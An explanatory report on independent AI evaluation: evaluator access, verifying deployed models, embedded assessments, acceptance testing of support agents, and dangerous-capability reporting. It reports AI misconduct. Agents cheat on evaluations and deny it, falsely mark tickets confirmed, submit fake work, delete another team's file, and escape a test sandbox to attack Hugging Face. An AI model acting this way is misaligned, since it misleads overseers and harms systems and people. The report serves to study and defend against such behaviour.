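Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A criminal who obtained a version of a model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

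Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

The size of these risks depends on how the developer provides access. Evaluators can run tests through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or work in the developer's offices on temporary accounts that log every file they open. Other industries already use such controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

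Developers have shown they can provide fairly deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Security concerns are a good reason to control how evaluators work, but a weaker reason to refuse them this much access. They are a stronger reason not to share training methods or full internal calculations, since a developer can't take back a leaked secret.

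### How long a test takes

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have. They usually can't build a scaffold for the new model, fix a test that breaks, or investigate a surprising result. These tasks are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability, so a low score after a short test may only mean that the evaluators were rushed. They also have less time for repeated trials. AISI saw 3 successes in 10 attempts on its simulated network, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would have been about 21% to 40%.

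A developer can partly make up for a short test by giving evaluators deeper access, such as to token probabilities, which give precise estimates from fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because the evaluators won't have time to read them. During a long test, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version the evaluators never tested.

### Checking a model by its answers

An evaluator who sends prompts to a developer's server sees only the answers, so the server could be running any checkpoint. A developer might tell evaluators it is giving them the model it plans to sell and later replace it with a cheaper one. The simplest way to catch this is to compare the two systems' answers statistically:

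1. During the test, the evaluator sends the model some short prompts, many times each, and saves the answers.
2. After the release, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public product with the same settings.
3. The evaluator calculates how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. The evaluator mixes the answers to each prompt together, divides them at random into two new sets, and calculates the difference again. A computer repeats this thousands of times.
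5. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two sets probably came from different systems.

Suppose the tested model outputs "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a color, and the product does so 50% of the time. With about 390 answers from each, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the product's rate were 58%, the evaluator would need about 9,500 answers from each for the same chance.

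Even the larger test would cost only about $7 at Claude Mythos 5's launch prices, assuming 10,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, 10-token answers, and no reasoning before the model answers.

The answers can differ because the developer replaced the model or because it only changed the instructions or filters. A replacement can also give matching answers, since two checkpoints might name colors equally often and still differ greatly at writing exploits. A dishonest developer could recognize the evaluator's prompts and send them to the original model, so the evaluator should use ordinary customer accounts. Outsiders can't use this method on a model that only the developer's staff can reach.

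### Checking a model by its hardware

Attestation is signed evidence that a particular program or model produced a result. When it comes from secure hardware, the process works roughly like this:

1. During the test, the evaluator records a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
2. Later, the evaluator sends a new random number to the system that customers use.
3. A secure chip in that system computes the hash of the model and program it has loaded.
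4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with the recorded one.

The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old signature. Unlike a comparison of answers, a matching hash shows that the weights are identical. But even a harmless update changes the hash, and the signature covers only the machine that produced it. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

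*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Any attempt to open the case would erase the signing key. Such a system could run a secret benchmark on a developer's server without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the weights. Early versions may have to compromise on security, according to the paper.

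Model size is an obstacle for existing secure computing technology. According to Petrie and colleagues, secure computing on graphics processors did not yet work across several processors at once in April 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least six processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

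### Checking a model by mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a secret model produced a score without revealing the model. It doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer:

1. The developer publishes a hash commitment to the weights.
2. The evaluator then supplies the questions and the scoring rule.
3. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights give certain answers, and that these answers score, say, 80%.
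4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.
5. After the release, the developer can attach a similar proof to an answer it gives a customer, to show that the answer came from the same weights.

The main obstacle is cost, because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so one that uses a trillion weights performs about 10¹⁵ operations to write 500 tokens. Proving a calculation takes much more computing than doing it. If the proof took 1,000 times as much, proving the results of a test that costs $1,000 to run would cost about $1 million. Charnock and colleagues think these proofs will probably have to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on a large scale.

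Even a perfect proof would not show that the test was good. For now, an evaluator who works inside the company may find it easier to look up which checkpoint the servers are running.

### Who controls the assessment

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

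| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | METR, within a broad role | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | The institute, within the access it gets |
| Who pays | Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | Taxpayers |
| Who can redact | Anthropic | OpenAI | Depends on the agreement |
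| Who can delay or block publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for time to fix problems | Depends on the agreement |

The last column is vague because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the public rarely sees the contracts under which developers share non-public information.

Anthropic's redactions have already limited what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

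METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report would probably not have persuaded it that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

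A developer's power to block publication can mislead readers even if the developer never uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews that nobody knows about, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. Announcing a review before it starts reduces this problem, because people will notice if the report never appears. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the METR team's findings under the new arrangement.

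OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish results about such models. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix any problems before assessors publish them.

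Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

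A developer that controls the scope of an assessment may be able to withhold evidence without redacting anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project covering training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said in December that OpenAI had interpreted this scope as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called that a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work.

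### Money and personal ties

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

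Refusing payment doesn't guarantee independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR's published disagreements suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. But the objection about authority is hard to answer while access is voluntary, since a developer can end an arrangement that becomes inconvenient.

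Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms for every audit, so that a developer can't seek out a lenient auditor.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two evaluators can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

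| Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, mostly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the company more fully | Not yet feasible |
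| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

How far readers can rely on an evaluation (its assurance level) depends on more than what the evaluator receives (the access level). An evaluator could have white-box access to a model and still provide little assurance if the developer chose which checkpoint to hand over. Assurance also expires, because models and the software around them keep changing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want those findings withdrawn automatically when the conditions change.

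Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that developers' safety claims are ready for auditing. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop such methods if the evidence stays private. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts can't help interpret this evidence while it remains redacted.

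## How a buyer can test an agent before paying

A company that wants to buy a support agent can run it on real tickets that the vendor has never seen, so it doesn't need the kind of access that METR negotiated with Anthropic. It can use these tickets for an acceptance test, which the agent must pass before the company pays for it. In the invented example below, an online shop that receives 5,000 tickets a month tests the claim "our agent resolves 80% of support tickets on its own."

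### Deciding what counts as success

The shop starts by writing down the outcome that each kind of ticket should produce. A refund request succeeds if the right amount has gone to the right customer, the order record shows it, and the reply is accurate. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct such as "intelligence," which they can't. The shop can test whether the agent sent the right refund, which is a criterion, but should leave out whether it "understands our customers," which is a construct.

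Some mistakes should fail the whole ticket even if the rest of the work is good, such as paying a stranger or revealing another customer's address. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells Devin, has a similar rule: a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). The benchmark tests whether the people who maintain a program would accept the AI's change to it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). For *FrontierCode 2.0*, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria cover things the instructions never mention but a careful programmer would do, such as fixing the same bug where it occurs elsewhere in the code.

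Models that look alike on older tests can be far apart on newer ones, as scores from the FrontierCode 2.0 launch and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) show:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

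A buyer who saw only the first column would choose SWE-2. Its score fell by more than half on FrontierCode 2.0, even though Cognition had a reason to go easy on its own model. Harder tasks explain part of the fall, since the model solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores are weighted totals of many criteria, so they don't give the share of changes that a maintainer would accept.

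In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, much as the shop plans to do with its own. They gave the models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and applied the standards Epoch expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That figure is also a share of requirements met, and a chart that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still be unusable, so the shop should count only the tickets an agent completes in full.

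### Choosing the tickets and hiding them

The buyer gives the vendor 50 customer tickets to configure its agent, then tests the agent on 200 others. These should come from a recent period after configuration was finished, because the vendor may have used older tickets in its preparations. A computer draws the 200 at random from all the tickets customers sent in that period, including the angry, confusing and abandoned ones, because staff would probably favor clear tickets.

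The agent works in a copy of the shop's systems, restored to their state when each ticket arrived, with invented names and card numbers. The shop must delete its staff's replies and later notes from this copy, because a note such as "refunded in full, item damaged" would reveal the answer. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in real use.

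The copy also needs to be sealed off from the real payment system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can see the tickets once the test begins, so the shop should draw a new set for any later test.

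An agent that passes the replay of old tickets should then go through a live trial, because a replay can't show whether a customer would have written back to complain. For two weeks, the shop assigns incoming tickets at random to the agent or to staff, and counts how many customers in each group write again about the same problem within seven days. The replay should come first because any mistakes in the live trial hurt real customers.

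### Running the test

Before the test, the buyer and vendor sign a page that specifies the model version, the instructions, the tools, and the limits on time and computing for each ticket. The agent gets one attempt. The vendor may choose any set-up that it will supply at the quoted price.

A log records everything people do during the test, whether they work for the vendor or the shop. If someone approves, corrects or finishes the agent's work, the ticket no longer counts as resolved "on its own," and the shop writes down the minutes spent. Sending all 200 tickets at once makes it harder to hide a call center like Nate's.

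The agent itself may also cheat by satisfying a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A support agent might mark a ticket "confirmed by customer" when the customer never replied. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models tested did not admit to cheating when asked. The shop should rely on the log and the state of its records, and ignore the agent's own account.

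How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

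| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates apply to its scenarios, and a company whose systems offer fewer shortcuts should see less cheating.

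Agents have more reason to cheat when they know how their work will be checked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. The shop should hide its grading rules from the agent and start each ticket in a fresh copy of the system, so the agent can't see how it handled earlier ones.

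The shop can also plant a shortcut in the test to see whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) includes shortcuts in its test tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The shop could leave the "confirmed by customer" box open to the agent and have the database report every use of it.

### Grading without knowing who did the work

The shop's staff resolved the same 200 tickets when the tickets first arrived, so the shop can compare the agent with its present process without paying anyone to redo the work. The shop removes all names, mixes the 400 outcomes together, and has two graders judge each outcome without knowing whether a person or the agent produced it. A third grader settles disagreements. Graders may recognize an AI's writing style, which is another reason to grade mainly on what happened to the order and the money.

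Two graders are necessary because even careful people disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded programming work using the same rubric and showed almost no agreement. They were also inconsistent when they regraded the same work.

Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is. If two graders each pass 80% of outcomes at random, they will still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

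κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders agree on 84% of outcomes and would agree on 68% by chance, their kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is that low on the first 50 outcomes, the shop should clarify its criteria and start grading again.

Using an AI grader would be cheaper, but it may overstate an agent's success rate. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 results, says that AI graders calibrated on older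 models overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model.

Claude Fable 5 met the human graders' standard on 16.1% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%. Export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best agents can probably do more of this work now.

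### How many tickets are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a true success rate of *p* solves 20 tickets out of 20 with probability *p*²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.86. A buyer who sees 20 successes in 20 tickets can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 86%. To show a rate above 95% at the same confidence, the agent would have to solve 59 tickets without a failure. For a rate above 99%, it would have to solve 299.

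Suppose a second vendor charges more and claims a 90% success rate. The shop wants to avoid paying extra for another 80% agent. If it tests the agent on 100 tickets and requires at least 87 successes, an agent whose true rate is 80% passes about 5% of the time, and one whose true rate is 90% passes about 88% of the time.

Comparing the two agents directly takes more tickets because both scores are subject to luck. If each agent gets its own random sample, the number of tickets that each one needs is approximately:

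*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 80% and 90%, *n* is 199, which is why the shop drew 200 tickets. The shop can often use fewer if it gives both agents the same tickets. If the better agent alone solves 15% of the tickets and the other alone solves 5%, about 155 are enough.

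None of these tests shows whether the agent is consistent. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run succeeds in all of eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Consistency matters to the shop because many customers ask nearly the same question, and it can't give some of them the right refund and others the wrong one. The shop should therefore run some tickets eight times each.

Repeated runs can't replace new tickets, though. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same ticket, *k* runs on each of *n* tickets estimate the average success rate only as precisely as single runs on *nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) separate tickets. With a correlation of 0.5, eight runs on each of 25 tickets, or 200 runs in total, are only as precise as single runs on about 44 tickets.

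Even the best models are inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on all four variants across repeated tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%.

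The exam probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on everyday questions, because its authors built it from prompts that at least one model had already failed. It also tests models without tools. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a shop whose customers send photographs of damaged goods should include enough of those tickets in its sample.

### What each correct result costs

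Suppose the agent resolves 160 of the 200 tickets correctly, gets 12 wrong, and hands 28 to the staff, who get one of those wrong. Its success rate matches the 80% the vendor promised, but whether the shop should buy it depends on the cost of the whole process. The vendor charges $1 a ticket, staff time costs $6 a ticket, and the shop estimates that each wrong outcome costs it $40 in repairs and lost business.

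| | Staff only | Agent, then staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fees | $0 | $200 |
| Staff time | $1,200 | $168 |
| Wrong outcomes | $400 (10 tickets) | $520 (13 tickets) |
| Total cost | $1,600 | $888 |
| Correct outcomes | 190 | 187 |
| Cost per correct outcome | $8.42 | $4.75 |

With 13 errors in 200 tickets, the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. At 11%, the shop would have 22 errors and pay about $7 for each correct outcome, which is still less than it pays now. The comparison depends more on the estimate that a wrong outcome costs $40. If it costs more than about $257, as it might for a bank or a pharmacy, the three extra errors make the agent the more expensive choice.

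The same calculation helps interpret the Remote Labor Index, whose projects were worth about $600 on average. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so if it always spent the full amount, each acceptable project cost about $930. Opus 4.8 had half the success rate but a budget of only $50, so on the same assumption each acceptable project cost about $600. Neither figure includes paying someone to identify the acceptable projects.

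### What to put in the contract

The vendor can change the product after the test, so the contract should name the model version and set-up that passed and promise a minimum success rate for them under the same grading rules. A vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to keep an old version running, so the shop should ask for notice of any change and the right to test again before it takes effect.

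The retest needs a rule for an agent that fails by chance. With 100 new tickets and a pass mark of 87, an agent that still succeeds on 90% of tickets has a 12% chance of failing. If the contract allows a second test on 100 more new tickets before any penalty applies, the chance of that agent failing both is 1.5%. An agent whose success rate has dropped to 80% has about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the two.

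Payment by result gives the vendor a reason to supply a good agent, but it can also reward guessing. At $1.25 for each correct resolution, the agent above earns its vendor $200. Suppose the vendor adjusts it to answer the 28 difficult tickets as well, and it gets half of them wrong. The vendor now earns $217.50, but the agent makes 14 more errors. If the vendor also had to pay $10 for each error, it would earn $80 with the original agent and lose $42.50 with the adjusted one.

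A vendor that earns *f* for each correct answer and pays *L* for each wrong one profits from answering only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(*f* + *L*), which is 89% here. The shop can raise *L* if it wants the agent to hand over more tickets.

Each of these terms depends on the vendor's records, so the shop also needs the right to inspect them. It could check 100 randomly chosen tickets from each quarter's invoice. If the customer gave up in 12 of them, the vendor refunds 12% of the bill. The logs must include the model version, every action the agent took and every human intervention, or the shop can't tell whether the warranty still applies.

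### Licenses that forbid publishing results

A buyer that tests an agent may not be allowed to share the results. Database licenses have often included a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. The clause is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who helped produce a comparison in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then put such a ban in its license.

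A ban on publishing test results suppresses careful tests as well as careless ones, so buyers can no longer assume that a bad product would have attracted bad reviews. Vendors can respond that a careless or hostile tester can make a good product look slow. A fairer clause would let customers publish any result as long as they also publish enough detail for the vendor to repeat the test.

Gray Swan publishes scores for named models from many developers, but an ordinary customer's contract may not permit this. A shop buying an agent should check both the vendor's terms and those of the company that supplies the model for limits on benchmarking, on publishing performance data and on use for "competitive analysis." It should negotiate any exceptions before signing and, at a minimum, keep the right to show its results to regulators, its own advisers and other prospective buyers.

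### Buyers too small for a trial

If two graders each spend ten minutes on each of 400 outcomes, the grading takes 133 hours in total. At $40 an hour that costs about $5,300, and an engineer might charge $8,000 to build the copy of the shop's systems. The agent in the example saves $3.56 a ticket, so a shop with 5,000 tickets a month recovers the combined $13,300 in less than a month, while one with 100 tickets a month needs more than three years.

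The smaller shop can still screen out a very bad agent. On a test of 20 tickets with a pass mark of 15, an agent that succeeds half the time passes only 2% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time passes 80% of the time. Monthly contracts also help, because the shop can leave if the agent performs poorly.

Small buyers can get better evidence by sharing a test. Ten shops that use the same sales software could each contribute 20 tickets and pay about $1,330 for a shared trial. Public bodies could do this through the GovAI Coalition, which already asks vendors a common set of questions. Public trackers such as Gray Swan's are free, but they usually test a model rather than the product a vendor has built on it.

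A shared result is an average, so an agent that scores 80% across ten shops might score 95% at one and 50% at another. Each shop should also check the result on its own 20 tickets, which are enough to reveal a gap that large. The group also needs new tickets for every round and a test manager whom no vendor pays, because vendors have more to gain from preparing for a test that decides ten sales instead of one.

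## What developers report about dangerous capabilities

Almost nobody outside an AI company can safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the public depends mainly on the developer's own dangerous-capability evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers usually report the results in system cards.

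### Reasons to exaggerate a danger and to play it down

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can help or hurt the developer that reports it. It advertises the model, because a model that can break into well-protected software can probably do other difficult programming too. But it can delay a launch, commit the developer to expensive safeguards, or help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about a risk. Officials can also step in, as the US Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

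In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards costing $50 million to any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous skills, and each extra point it reports brings in $1 million of sales. If its model really scores 70, reporting 59 loses $11 million in sales but saves the $50 million. If its model scores 40, reporting 59 gains $19 million in sales. When nobody can check the score, the developer does best by reporting 59 in both cases. Real incentives are more complicated, but a cluster of results just under a threshold is a reason for suspicion.

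The developer whose model scores 70 can get a lower score without lying by giving the testers little time, skipping the extra training that would bring out the model's full ability, or testing the model with its safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about testing with safeguards on, because a model that looks harmless behind them may be dangerous once somebody finds a way around them.

### What a checkable report contains

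STREAM, which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. To see how its criteria apply, imagine a system card with this sentence: "Our model scored 45% on a 100-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the expert average of 50%, so it does not add serious risk."

STREAM first covers what the developer tested. The developer's report should explain which threat the test is relevant to, give the number and type of questions, show an example with the model's answer, and describe the scoring. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing alone would score about 25%. Developers also alter published tests. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. That made the test harder and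 more realistic, but readers can't compare the score with earlier ones unless the developer documents the change.

The section on elicitation should name the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods testers used to get the model's best performance. Suppose the model in the example refused 30 of the 100 questions and got 45 of the remaining 70 right, or 64%. If it would have done equally well on the 30 it refused, its real ability is well above the expert average, and the system card's conclusion is wrong.

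Developers should describe the human comparison in as much detail as the model's score. An "expert average" of 50% could come from ten tired graduate students or from thirty virologists with a day to work and internet access. STREAM asks developers to report how they recruited these people, how they motivated them to do their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer that has no human comparison should explain why and offer an alternative.

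Full results include the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and scores under other test conditions. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 45% is about 35% to 55%. The expert average is within that range, so even if the model answered every question, the test can't show that it is worse than the experts.

The report should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If the developer had committed to ruling out the danger only when the whole interval fell below 50%, this result would have failed. Without such a rule, the developer can decide after seeing the score that 45% is low enough. STREAM also asks how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the interpretation. These details are unusual in a technical report, but readers could learn from them whether a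 bad result could still have stopped the launch.

Some of these details could help an attacker, so STREAM has developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The standard covers only the reporting, though, so a developer could satisfy every item while describing a poor test.

### Many evaluations, few methods

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of a model after release. They found that companies tended to report evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often said little about their methods and gave outsiders too little information to repeat the work. Only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data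 overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model had already seen the answers.

Poor disclosure of methods therefore affects both promotional claims and warnings about danger. Customers who doubt a programming score can try the product themselves, but readers have no safe way to check a biological-weapons score.

The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall may partly reflect changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies. They also collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not prepare a report. But scores also fell sharply for several companies included in both years, including Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14.

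Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, publishing the index puts pressure on the least open companies but little on those with the most capable models.

### Models that only the developer uses

A model that a developer uses only internally may never get a system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list of disclosures to fill this gap. The list covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. It includes models that are also sold to customers, because a flaw in a model with this kind of access could spread to its successors.

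| Category | What the developer would disclose | What outsiders would learn | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of computing used internally | How far ahead the internal models are | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human steering, share of training changes that experts review | How far a mistake could spread | Competitors learn its working methods |
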